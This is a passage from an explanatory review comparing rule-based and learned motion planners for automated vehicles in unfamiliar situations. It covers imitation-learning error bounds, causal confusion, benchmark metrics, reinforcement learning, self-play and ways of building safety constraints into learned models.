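# Explicit constraints versus learned models for the safety of automated vehicles in unfamiliar situations

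## How does an automated vehicle decide where to drive, and what makes a situation unfamiliar?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software steers, accelerates and brakes for part or all of a journey. Several times a second, a software component called the planner decides where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds and how fast. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point.

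Engineers build planners in two broad ways. A learned planner makes decisions using a model trained on data or in simulation. An explicit planner, which many papers call rule-based, searches or optimises over candidate trajectories using costs and conditions that engineers wrote. Learned driving is an old idea. In the late 1980s, a neural network named ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), hand-engineered software nevertheless dominated for more than two decades, and the industry turned decisively towards learned driving in 2024 and 2025. This shift has reopened the question of which approach is safer. That question is hardest to answer when a vehicle meets something that was absent from the training data and that the engineers did not anticipate.

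### From sensors to steering

The classical design processes data in a sequence of stages. Cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite receivers collect raw data. A localisation layer matches the data against a map to find the position of the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle under discussion. Perception then detects and classifies objects, identifies the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts their movements over several seconds. The planner uses all this to produce a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

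A learned planner can handle only the planning step, whereas engineers train an end-to-end model to cover every step from sensor data to trajectory or controls. Few end-to-end models are now a single undivided network. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to any system trained with the driving output as its final objective, including systems with recognisable internal parts. UniAD, an influential example, has modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and occupancy (which areas other objects fill), all of which support a learned planner.

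Explicit planners also depend on learning, because a neural network usually produces the list of objects they work from. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception fixed and replaced only its planner, testing sixteen textbook planners in its place. These received UniAD's tracked road users with six seconds of forecasts, its masks of the drivable area, the ego vehicle's motion and a navigation command such as "left". They returned six waypoints half a second apart, the same format as UniAD's own plan. They had no other information about the street. If perception misses a pedestrian altogether, an explicit planner cannot apply its constraints about pedestrians to that person.

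So the practical choice is usually about which component determines the final trajectory, rather than whether to use learning at all. Even there, the two approaches mix. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, list planners in which a model guides a search, an optimiser corrects a model's proposal, or a model scores candidates generated by a classical method. Look also points out that rule-based planners' earlier wins came in tests that supplied perfect object positions and a detailed map, so the tests did not include the perception problem.

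### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the data that a model was trained on. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, put this as a condition on probability. Let $x$ be a sensor reading, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the training data. The reading is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0.$$

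On this definition, a situation is unfamiliar relative to a particular dataset, whether or not it is dangerous. A pedestrian jumping out from behind a parked car is dangerous but may be familiar. One older catalogue counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet Schmidt and colleagues note that the BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision operate only in jams. A case also stops being a corner case once examples of it are added to the training data.

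The simplest kind of unfamiliar situation is unusual sensor input. Fog, an overexposed image or a blurred camera changes the readings but not what they represent, so a cyclist seen through fog is still a cyclist. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but the relation between inputs and labels $p(y \mid x)$ does not.

New road layouts and new objects, such as an unfamiliar animal on the road, can make a situation unfamiliar even when the sensors work perfectly. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a model only in Las Vegas and then ran it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) had earlier tested models trained in one simulated town on hills, roundabouts and abnormal turns.

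Other road users can behave strangely on an ordinary road in good light. In HUGSIM, a simulator that Look used, some of the inserted cars steer straight at the ego vehicle. Each camera image may look normal when this happens, so a detector that examines images one at a time could miss it. Schmidt and colleagues leave cases that depend on how a scene develops over time to future work.

The ego vehicle can also drift into positions that are absent from its training data. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, and competent drivers rarely stray halfway onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from there. A small error puts the vehicle slightly off the human path, where the model has fewer examples to go on, so its next error is likely to be larger. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provokes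 this drift by adding random disturbances to the acceleration and steering commands. Some last about half a second, as a proxy for crosswinds or misaligned wheels. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward, usually in simulation, which exposes the model to its own mistakes during training.

An explicit planner has no training data of its own for a new situation to differ from. But unfamiliar images and objects can still affect its decisions through learned perception, and unfamiliar behaviour can affect them through forecasts of what other road users will do.

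Manufacturers try to limit exposure to unfamiliar situations by defining an operational design domain, which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which they intend a system. But a vehicle inside that domain can still encounter situations outside its training distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may never learn it if only a handful of training images contain it. Choices made in training can also cause the model to miss a sign that the data cover. Restrictions such as a boundary on a map or a ban on driving in heavy rain can exclude conditions outside the domain, like the Chinese sign, but they do not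 address the other two cases.

### Hard constraints and soft costs

Engineers can write a safety requirement into a planner in two forms. A hard constraint is a condition that every accepted trajectory must meet, whatever it costs in speed or comfort. A soft cost is a penalty that other goals can outweigh. In symbols, the planner looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that minimises

$$J(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\tau) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } j.$$

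The terms $c_i$ are soft penalties, for discomfort or delay for instance, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each one counts relative to the others. The conditions $g_j$ are hard constraints, which the chosen plan must satisfy regardless of the penalties.

Suppose a planner can either pass a cyclist too closely now or wait four seconds, and it chooses the option with fewer penalty points. If each second of delay adds 3 points and the close pass adds 10, waiting totals 12, so the planner passes. Raising the close-pass penalty to 13 makes it wait, but if the delay grows to five seconds, waiting totals 15 and the planner passes again. If clearance is a hard constraint, the planner rules out the close pass before comparing totals.

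An explicit safety requirement can be a hard constraint or a penalty. One of Look's planners generates candidate trajectories with various sideways offsets, durations and final speeds. It discards those that collide, penalizes those that leave the drivable area, and picks the remaining candidate that scores best on its cost function. The collision test compares the ego vehicle's planned position with the forecast position of each road user, so a candidate that passes is collision-free only relative to the forecast. Karnchanachari and colleagues observe that a cost function for human-like driving is difficult to write by hand and that many projects put tremendous effort into tuning one.

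Pure imitation learning has neither element in this explicit form. Training rewards the model for staying close to the human trajectory, and the model avoids collisions to the extent that it learns to do so from drivers who avoided them.

### Why agreement with a human driver is weak evidence

The easiest way to test a planner is to give it a recorded situation and measure how far its planned trajectory is from the human driver's. A common measure is the average displacement error, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$ and $p_t$ is the human's. This test is called open-loop because the planner's output has no effect on what happens next.

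Distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of safety, partly because several manoeuvres can be right, as *NuPlan* (2021), the paper that first proposed the nuPlan benchmark, pointed out. One driver may wait behind a double-parked van while another goes round it, and they end up many metres apart though neither has done wrong. Half a metre of error can also be harmless in a wide lane but fatal beside a truck. A more serious problem is that the test puts the vehicle back on the human's path at each recorded moment, however badly the planner does, so errors cannot accumulate into the drift described above. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or recovery.

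Limited evidence suggests that a model's displacement error is a poor guide to how well it drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the displacement error of seven driving models with the score each earned when it drove in simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36. The negative sign is expected, since less error should mean better driving, but with only seven models the result is statistically indistinguishable from no correlation ($p = 0.43$). UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score. The paper also cites an older finding that a small network given only the vehicle's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the scene, achieved the best open-loop results of its day on a standard dataset.

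Better open-loop measures exist. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a four-second plan for collisions, departures from the road and progress, while the other road users replay their recorded movements. For eight models, its overall score correlated at 0.90 with closed-loop driving. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress component alone, but only 0.45 for the collision component. The model with the best collision record came third in NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. A high driving score therefore partly reflects progress along the road. *DriveE2E* (2025) also partly supports open-loop tests. On difficult and varied scenarios, the model furthest from the human trajectories drove worst, although the model closest to them did not drive best.

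In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the ego vehicle, and each new decision starts from its new position. The result therefore reflects drift, recovery and, depending on the simulator, the reactions of other road users. In a non-reactive test, other road users replay their recorded movements, so if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, a car behind may drive into it. In a reactive test, they respond to the ego vehicle, usually according to a simple formula for following the car ahead.

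Closed-loop simulation can also miss hazards. Most recordings come from sensors on a car, so they omit some people who were hidden behind parked vehicles or buildings. Canevaro and colleagues warn that when the planner leaves the recorded path, it may drive through space that is empty in the simulator but was occupied on the real street, and the test then overstates the planner's safety.

Much of the comparative research uses nuPlan, a simulator that Karnchanachari and colleagues built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its scenarios last 15 seconds, and planners receive accurate object positions instead of raw sensor data, so standard nuPlan does not test odd sensor input. Each scenario earns a closed-loop score, which papers usually report on a scale from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress along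 the route (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2), multiplied by penalties for violations. Serious violations reduce it to zero, and some lesser ones halve it. *nuPlan-R* (2025), an extension of the benchmark, lists the serious violations as severe collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving and extremely low progress. A planner that commits no violation, earns 0.8 for progress and gets full marks elsewhere scores $(5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16$, or about 94. The benchmark score is the mean over all scenarios, so a mean of 90 can come from scoring about 90 in every scenario or from scoring near 100 in nine out of ten and zero in the tenth. According to *CaRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for planners, simulation errors usually make a perfect 100 unattainable. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) adds that the score depends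 mainly on short-term actions and little on consistent long-term planning.

### What is in dispute

Nebot and Berrio Perez argue for learned models because the variety of traffic is effectively unlimited, so no team can write a rule for every rare event. They say that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond properly to roadworks and emergency vehicles without anyone having programmed the response. Karnchanachari and colleagues, however, warn that learned planning lacks formal safety guarantees, which makes it potentially unsafe and hard to certify.

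There is disagreement about whether broad training keeps a model safe in situations that its data do not contain, and whether engineers can make such a model satisfy a safety constraint everywhere, including in those situations. It is also disputed how much explicit constraints improve safety, since a planner applies them to a learned model's picture of the street and to assumptions about what other people will do next.

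## Why do learned driving models fail in unfamiliar situations, and how far does training help?

Theorists have studied compounding error more closely than any other failure of learned planners. It occurs when a planner strays from the human driver's path and then drifts further away, and it can start on an ordinary road in good weather. A model can also fail because it relies on a cue that merely accompanies good driving, or because it has no experience of the event in front of it. Newer training methods reduce drift considerably, but their effect on the other failures is harder to establish.

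### How one small error leads to others

Suppose a planner trained by imitation makes ten decisions a second and steers slightly too little on a gentle bend. By the next decision, the vehicle is a few centimetres wide of the line that human drivers took. From this slightly unfamiliar position, the model may hold the wheel steady, as drivers on the proper line would have done, and the vehicle drifts further out. After a second or two it may be near the kerb.

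Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model's decision differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert visits. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

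where $J(\pi)$ is the model's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's. The square arises because the model has $T$ chances to make its first error, and after that error it may get every remaining decision wrong.

At ten decisions a second, a 15-second drive contains $T = 150$ decisions. If the model errs once in a thousand decisions, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the bound on extra cost is $150^2 \times 0.001 = 22.5$. If errors had no effect on later decisions, the expected number of errors would be $150 \times 0.001 = 0.15$.

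Ordinary driving may produce far fewer mistakes than the bound allows. But Ross and colleagues also cite an artificial sequence-prediction task in which mistakes do grow with the square of the sequence's length. With the same numbers, that task's formula gives about 10 mistakes, which is less than half of 22.5 but nearly 70 times 0.15.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training examples in the places where the model itself ends up. Engineers first train a model on the expert's driving. They then let the model drive, ask the expert for the right decision in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include the model's typical mistakes and the way back from them. The bound becomes

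$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the maximum extra cost of one wrong decision if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$ and $\epsilon_N = 0.001$, the term that grows with $T$ is 0.15, the same as if errors did not compound.

Comparing 22.5 with 0.15 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The smaller figure omits the constant $O(1)$, and $\epsilon$ in the imitation bound measures errors on the expert's path, while $\epsilon_N$ in the DAgger bound is the error of the best single model across all the situations that successive models encountered, including awkward positions where the right decision is harder to learn. The proof also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex loss, a condition that deep networks do not generally meet.

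The value of $u$ is small when an expert could correct a mistake within a few steps, as after a wobble in an empty lane. But if one wrong decision leads to a crash, $u$ can be as large as $T$. The bound then grows with $T^2$ again, so the guarantee is weakest for the most dangerous mistakes.

In the paper's driving experiment, a simple linear model steered a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart from 25-by-19-pixel images. Training on more laps by a human player did not reduce the number of falls from the track, because the laps were nearly alike and the model learned little from them about recovering. With DAgger, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitating model had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there.

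DAgger is awkward to use on real roads. Canevaro and colleagues point out that the expert is no longer available once the recording is over. Using DAgger would also require letting a half-trained model make mistakes in traffic.

### What later theory changed

The $T^2$ bound made imitation from recordings look inherently inefficient for long drives. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that part of this apparent inefficiency came from how theorists had analysed the problem. They analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual decision. If the expert always decides the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same network at every time step, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $T$. Doubling the length of a drive then doubles the number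 needed, rather than quadrupling it as in the older analysis. DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

Foster and colleagues support the result with experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, in which the gap between model and expert did not grow as the task became longer. However, their main analysis assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour. This may not hold if a human driver reacts to a sound or a glance that the network does not receive. Human drivers also vary in what they do behind a double-parked van, and Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, quadratic growth in the gap is sometimes unavoidable. The theorem covers performance only in the environment where the demonstrations were collected, so it does not guarantee performance in a new city.

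Steering raises a further difficulty because it is continuous. A network can match an expert's chess move exactly, but its steering angle will almost always be off by a fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some systems of this kind the error while driving is exponentially larger than the error on the expert's data. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation that increased by 5% with each decision would be about 1,500 times its original size after 150 decisions.

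Their result holds even for systems in which disturbances die away by themselves. The proof constructs two possible worlds that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. The expert's behaviour in each world is stable there but would be unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic rule the learner chooses to imitate the expert amplifies small errors in at least one of the worlds. In a simulation of such a system, a standard imitation model eventually did worse than random control inputs.

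This is a worst case that assumes the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know fairly well how a car responds to steering, so lane keeping on a dry road need not behave like the constructed example. They know much less about how other people will respond to the car. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways around the result, such as using demonstrations that are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, or having the model output several actions at a time, which is called action chunking.

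Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for both ideas in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Chunking works when the system is stable without feedback, because the model cannot keep reacting to its own small errors within a chunk. A planner that outputs a trajectory of several seconds already produces a chunk, but it usually replans many times a second and executes only the beginning. Executing the whole chunk would delay its response to a pedestrian.

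Where the system is not stable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the data include the expert's corrections. They show that noise of a fixed size is enough, without querying the expert repeatedly as DAgger does. On a simulated running robot, this method performed about as well as the interactive ones. The theorems explain why examples of recovery are valuable, but they assume that the expert can recover from the disturbances. They also concern the dynamics of a known task, so they do not cover a hazard absent from all the demonstrations, such as an overturned lorry.

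### Learning the wrong cue

A model can match human drivers' actions by relying on features that accompany those actions without causing them, a problem called causal confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as achieving a low error on recordings but performing poorly when it acts on its own.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model whose camera view includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian the driver is braking for. It has a lower training error than a model that can't see the dashboard but drives worse, because the light comes on only after something else has made the vehicle brake. De Haan and colleagues studied this by adding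 a misleading cue to the inputs of simple simulated tasks. Their remedy was to train a model that could work with many different sets of possible causes, then use trials in the environment to find the right set. They acknowledged that they had validated it only in settings simpler than real imitation problems.

In driving, the false cue a model is most likely to learn is often the previous action. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and then pulls away. At ten decisions a second, the rule "repeat the previous action" gets 299 of 300 decisions right. It misses only the decision to start moving when the light turns green. An error rate of 0.3% looks excellent in an open-loop test, but a model that follows this rule in closed loop never starts moving. The same rule can keep a car at a steady speed when it should brake.

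*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), by Wen and colleagues, studies this problem in models that can infer the previous action from several past observations. Removing the history would also remove useful information, such as how fast another car is approaching. Wen and colleagues instead trained an internal representation to keep the information needed to predict the next action and discard other information about the previous one. Unlike de Haan and colleagues' method, this needs no trials in the environment. They tested it on six simulated control tasks, and the gains were weaker when the inputs were images.

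The ego vehicle's own speed can act as a similar shortcut. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li and colleagues (2024) examined nuScenes, a standard driving dataset in which roughly three quarters of the examples involve driving straight ahead. They tested a model that received both camera images and ego speed. Its planned trajectories changed little when they blanked the images, but its error rose sharply when they altered the speed. This helps explain the earlier finding that a small network with no view of the scene could excel in open-loop tests. When a vehicle is going straight and nothing blocks the road, its current speed predicts well where it will be three seconds later.

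This kind of confusion makes "unlike the training data" hard to define. Each element of a scene may be common even though the usual relationship between them no longer holds, as when a car is moving at its normal speed towards a stationary queue. More data of the same kind will not necessarily help, because the false cue still predicts well in most new recordings. Examples that separate the cue from the cause help more, and closed-loop training is one way to generate them.

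### Creating mistakes artificially

In 2018, Waymo researchers described ChauffeurNet, an early attempt to give a driving model experience in recovering from deviations without endangering anyone. They trained it on about 30 million examples of human driving and found that imitation alone was not enough. So they also trained it to imitate synthetic recoveries, which they created by shifting the vehicle's position partway through recorded trajectories and fitting a smooth path back to the original route. Because some of these altered trajectories ended in a collision or left the road, they added training penalties for both.

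To discourage the model from copying the vehicle's past motion, the researchers removed that motion from some training examples, which forced the model to use the rest of the scene. The resulting model could get past a parked car that simpler versions could not, and the team tested it in simulation and on a real car.

This kind of training addresses unfamiliar positions of the ego vehicle, and later theory on noisy demonstrations suggests why it should. But the researchers choose how far to displace the vehicle, and the other road users continue along their recorded paths, so they don't react if it is half a metre out of place.

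### Letting the model experience the consequences

Closed-loop reinforcement learning goes further by training the model on situations its own mistakes create. If the model drifts towards the kerb, the next training example starts from there. The training objective is the total reward over the model's own trajectories, which compounding errors reduce. Copying the last action also no longer improves the objective unless it produces good driving.

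The main difficulty is defining good driving. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues note in *CIMRL* (2024), a blog post from the automated-vehicle company Nuro, that there is no agreed way to design a reward, particularly one that produces human-like behaviour. As a compromise, they let imitation models propose trajectories and use reinforcement learning to choose among them. In a public simulator, this reduced collisions compared with the imitation model alone, although the vehicle left the road slightly more often. The vehicle is also still limited to the manoeuvres that the imitation models propose.

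CaRL, the reinforcement-learning planner from 2025, uses a simpler reward based on the share of its route that the model completes. A serious violation ends the episode, and lesser faults multiply the reward by a factor below one. This reward let the researchers use very large batches of experience and train on about 500 million simulated steps in nuPlan. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected but limits how much each update changes the model.

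The clearest evidence that CaRL's training helps with drift comes from a benchmark by Canevaro and colleagues, which disturbs a planner's steering and acceleration commands. CaRL's overall score fell by at most 8%, even under strong disturbances. In these tests, the vehicle ends up slightly out of place on a mapped road, and the planner receives accurate object positions. CaRL's training includes no fog and no objects that perception cannot classify.

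### Learning from copies of itself

GIGAFLOW, a system that Apple researchers presented in 2025, replaces recorded and formula-driven traffic with self-play. Copies of the same model control many of the road users in a simulated world, and all learn from their encounters. They receive rewards for reaching their destinations and penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Varying the reward weights produces both cautious and aggressive drivers.

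The researchers trained a model on some 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human demonstrations. In their own simulator, it averaged more than 17 years of continuous driving between incidents, but the surrounding traffic was controlled by versions of the same model. The model also did well in existing benchmarks built on recordings of human driving, which is better evidence that its skills transfer.

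Self-play exposes a planner to negotiation that recordings cannot supply, such as two cars reaching a narrow gap together and each responding to the other's hesitation. But planners that learn only from each other can settle on habits that human drivers do not share. SPICED, a 2026 method, adds a small amount of human data to steer self-play towards human conventions. Self-play will also seldom include a driver who has fallen asleep or one who deliberately steers at other cars, because its models are rewarded for reaching their destinations.

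### Training without human trajectories

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, combines reinforcement learning with camera input. Simulating realistic camera images for millions of trial drives takes a lot of computation, so *DriveZero* first trains a planner called DriveRL, which receives exact object positions and a map. DriveRL then teaches a second planner that receives only camera images, the vehicle's own motion and a navigation command.

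DriveRL starts from random weights. Recorded nuPlan scenes provide its starting positions and goals, but it does not try to match the human trajectories. At each step $t$ it receives the reward

$$r_t = h_t + (1 - d_t)\left(g_t + \frac{1}{H}\prod_{k} q_{t,k}\right).$$

The term $h_t$ penalizes a serious safety event, which also ends the run and sets $d_t$ to 1. The term $g_t$ is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The number of steps in a run is $H = 110$. The six scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, compliance with traffic rules and comfort. Because the scores are multiplied, a comfortable ride cannot make up for dangerous driving in that part of the reward. For example, five perfect scores and a sixth of 0.2 give a product of 0.2.

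The team trained DriveRL, a network with only 5.7 million parameters, by running 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. Every run started from one of 922,703 recorded scenes. If every run lasted its full 22 seconds, the training amounted to roughly 330 years of simulated driving. On nuPlan's standard validation scenarios with replayed traffic, DriveRL scored 95.2, against 93.5 for the recorded human driving. At each decision, it can also sample up to 64 alternative actions, simulate each for five steps and switch if one is clearly better. This search raised its average score across six test settings by only 0.56 points.

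The camera planner learns by imitating the teacher, as other models imitate human drivers, and never drives in the simulator. For each recorded camera frame, the teacher produces a trajectory from the exact object positions, and the camera planner learns to reproduce it from the images. The teacher can recover from drift, but the frames come from places where a human driver took the car, so the camera planner does not practise recovering from its own errors. GigaPixel, a similar system that *DriveZero* uses as a comparison, includes this practice through a version of DAgger in which the trained teacher supplies the corrections. This removes DAgger's main practical obstacle, since a machine teacher is always available. DriveZero still scored slightly higher than GigaPixel on two benchmarks, but the systems differ in other ways, including their vision networks, so the comparison does not show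 how much the practice helps.

DriveZero compared different training targets for its camera planner. The planner scored 93.92 on NAVSIM when trained on human trajectories and slightly less, 93.61, when trained on trajectories from the teacher, DriveRL, for the same scenes. Adding DriveRL's trajectories to other destinations from each scene raised the score to 94.41. The teacher's trajectories were thus no better to copy than the human ones. The gain came from the added routes, such as a left turn where the human driver went straight, because a recording shows only the route the driver took.

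DriveZero reports that an enlarged version of its model, trained on additional simulated scenes, outscored the human driver on NAVSIM by 95.3 to 94.8. The model scored higher for progress (92.5 against 87.5) but slightly lower for avoiding collisions (99.2 against 100). Its lead came from covering more ground, in some cases where the human had hesitated on a clear road, so the higher overall score does not clearly indicate safer driving.

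Xiaomi has also run DriveRL on a small fleet, after training it on the company's own recordings with self-play and deliberately degraded perception. The DriveRL report describes a demonstration on a crowded urban road but gives no mileage or rate of human intervention, so it shows that the method can run on a real car but provides little evidence of how often it fails.

### Reasoning about rare scenes

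None of these simulators gives a planner general knowledge about the world. A person who sees a ball roll into the road expects a child to follow, even if that has never happened to them while driving. Vision-language models, which developers pretrain on large collections of images and text, may contain some of this knowledge.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025) uses such a model to produce a short written explanation and a trajectory. Its training examples pair recorded driving with text explaining the cause of each decision, such as slowing down because a cyclist is about to merge. After this imitation stage, NVIDIA applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the planner for explanations that a separate reasoning model grades highly and for trajectories that match its explanations.

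NVIDIA reported that its model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version trained only on trajectories, and had fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. In January 2026 the company released an open model and a simulator for further work. The 12% figure measures agreement with recorded trajectories, so it has the weaknesses of any open-loop test. Rewarding agreement between the model's text explanation and its trajectory makes the two more consistent, but does not prove that the explanation caused the decision.

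Speed was an obstacle to such models for a long time. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes LAD, a language-based planner that can produce a trajectory about 20 times a second, or about 10 times a second when it also writes out its reasoning. It learns from human trajectories and from questions and answers about traffic. If time runs out, it can skip the text and still return a plan.

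Ghosh and colleagues also found that many benchmark scenarios labelled "hard" are difficult mainly because of their geometry. A blocked lane, for example, may require only a lane change, which their improved rule-based planner can manage. A higher score on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model understands ambiguous scenes. LAD receives a list of road users and map elements rather than camera images, so it too depends on what the perception system detects.

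Language-based planning comes closest to handling new objects and odd combinations of familiar ones, because some of its knowledge comes from outside driving. It does not address the vehicle's own drift, which other parts of the training have to handle. It can also describe a scene fluently but incorrectly.

### Can enough experience make every situation familiar?

The case for learning does not depend on a training set that contains every possible event. Unfamiliarity is relative to the data, so each new example slightly reduces the range of unfamiliar situations. A model may also handle an event it has never encountered if the event resembles familiar ones in the respects that matter. For example, a mattress, a dead deer and a fallen branch look different, but all are obstacles of a certain size.

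Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a planner on about 35 hours of simulated driving on city streets and roundabouts in Parma, selecting examples to include rarer combinations of acceleration and curvature. They report that it generalised reliably to highways and to streets in other parts of the city. They credit the planner's input, which reduces the scene to an overhead plan of obstacles, drivable area, route and stopping places. A highway differs less from the training streets in such a plan than it would in camera images.

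*DriveZero* also suggests that more varied training helps with recovery, though it slightly worsens normal driving. It added 237,000 simulated scenes designed to lie outside the usual distribution. On a benchmark that tests ordinary starting positions and then displaced ones, the score rose by 8.3 points on displaced positions and fell by 1.8 on ordinary ones.

Training in simulation is limited because a simulator contains only what its makers or its data put there. Suppose an event happens at random, on average once in every 10,000 hours of driving. A dataset of 1,282 hours, the size of nuPlan, has about a 12% chance of containing it. Rerunning those recordings for 330 simulated years gives the model more practice at responding to what they contain, but it does not raise that chance. Similarly, a simulator whose rules exclude an event will not produce it even over a billion kilometres of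 driving.

DriveRL's training simulation shows how such limits arise. In the reported set-up, pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, and most other cars follow a formula or a recording. Someone who enters the recording late appears in the simulation only if the ego vehicle is still within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of where the human-driven car was at that moment. This rule is sensible, because people could otherwise appear in impossible places or on top of the vehicle. But it also means that the further the model departs from human driving, the fewer newcomers its manoeuvres are tested against.

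The test in Parma has a related weakness. The highways are new to the planner, but the cars on them follow the same kind of formula as the cars in training. The simulator also omits sensor noise, hidden road users and errors in the vehicle's estimated position. Ceresini and colleagues partly compensate by randomly shifting the positions and speeds of other road users during training. Their result is good evidence of how the planner handles new road geometry, but provides little evidence of how it handles strange behaviour by other road users or faulty perception.

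Random variation in simulation is the best answer to the objection that engineers cannot simulate situations they have not imagined. Engineers can simulate cars that wander across lanes without imagining a drunk driver, and a planner that copes with a wide range of wandering cars may cope with the drunk driver too. This works as long as the real event falls within the range of variation, but less well when it involves something the engineers did not think to vary, such as a traffic officer whose gestures contradict the lights.

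Results on HUGSIM, the simulator that inserts aggressive cars into reconstructed streets, suggest that broader training helps but has limits. Adding the simulated scenes to DriveZero's training raised its overall HUGSIM score from 39.4 to 46.6 out of 100, without any training on HUGSIM itself. Its score rose from 16.0 to 24.7 in the "Hard" group but fell from 28.7 to 27.6 in the "Extreme" group. DriveZero had outscored a human driver on NAVSIM, yet even with the added scenes it earned about a quarter of the available points in these two groups, the most difficult on HUGSIM.

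The evidence that simulated experience helps is strongest where engineers can easily generate the missing variation, especially in the ego vehicle's position and to a lesser extent in road layout and ordinary traffic. Handling unfamiliar objects and sensor conditions depends much more on the vision network. DriveZero's network learned from four existing vision models and a broad mix of internet and driving images. In two scenes shown in the paper, it separates unusual obstacles from the road surface more clearly than one of those models does. This is encouraging, but two selected images can't establish a failure rate.

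## Can a safety constraint be built into a learned model?

More training makes bad decisions rarer but does not rule them out. Engineers who want a firmer assurance, for example that the vehicle will stay on the road, can state the requirement explicitly and build it into the model. They can penalise violations during training, limit how much the model violates the requirement on average, add a layer that corrects the network's output, or steer a generative model while it produces a trajectory. Only the correcting layer constrains each individual decision, and that constraint is only as reliable as the model's representation of the street.

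### Penalties during training

The simplest method adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) + \sum_j w_j\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[v_j(s, \pi_\theta(s))\big].$$

Here $v_j$ measures how badly the output of the model $\pi_\theta$ in scene $s$ violates requirement $j$, $D$ is the distribution of training scenes, and the weight $w_j$ sets how much the violation counts. In reinforcement learning, engineers subtract the same kind of term from the reward. Either way, the penalty acts only during training, and no part of the trained model checks whether a plan meets the requirement.

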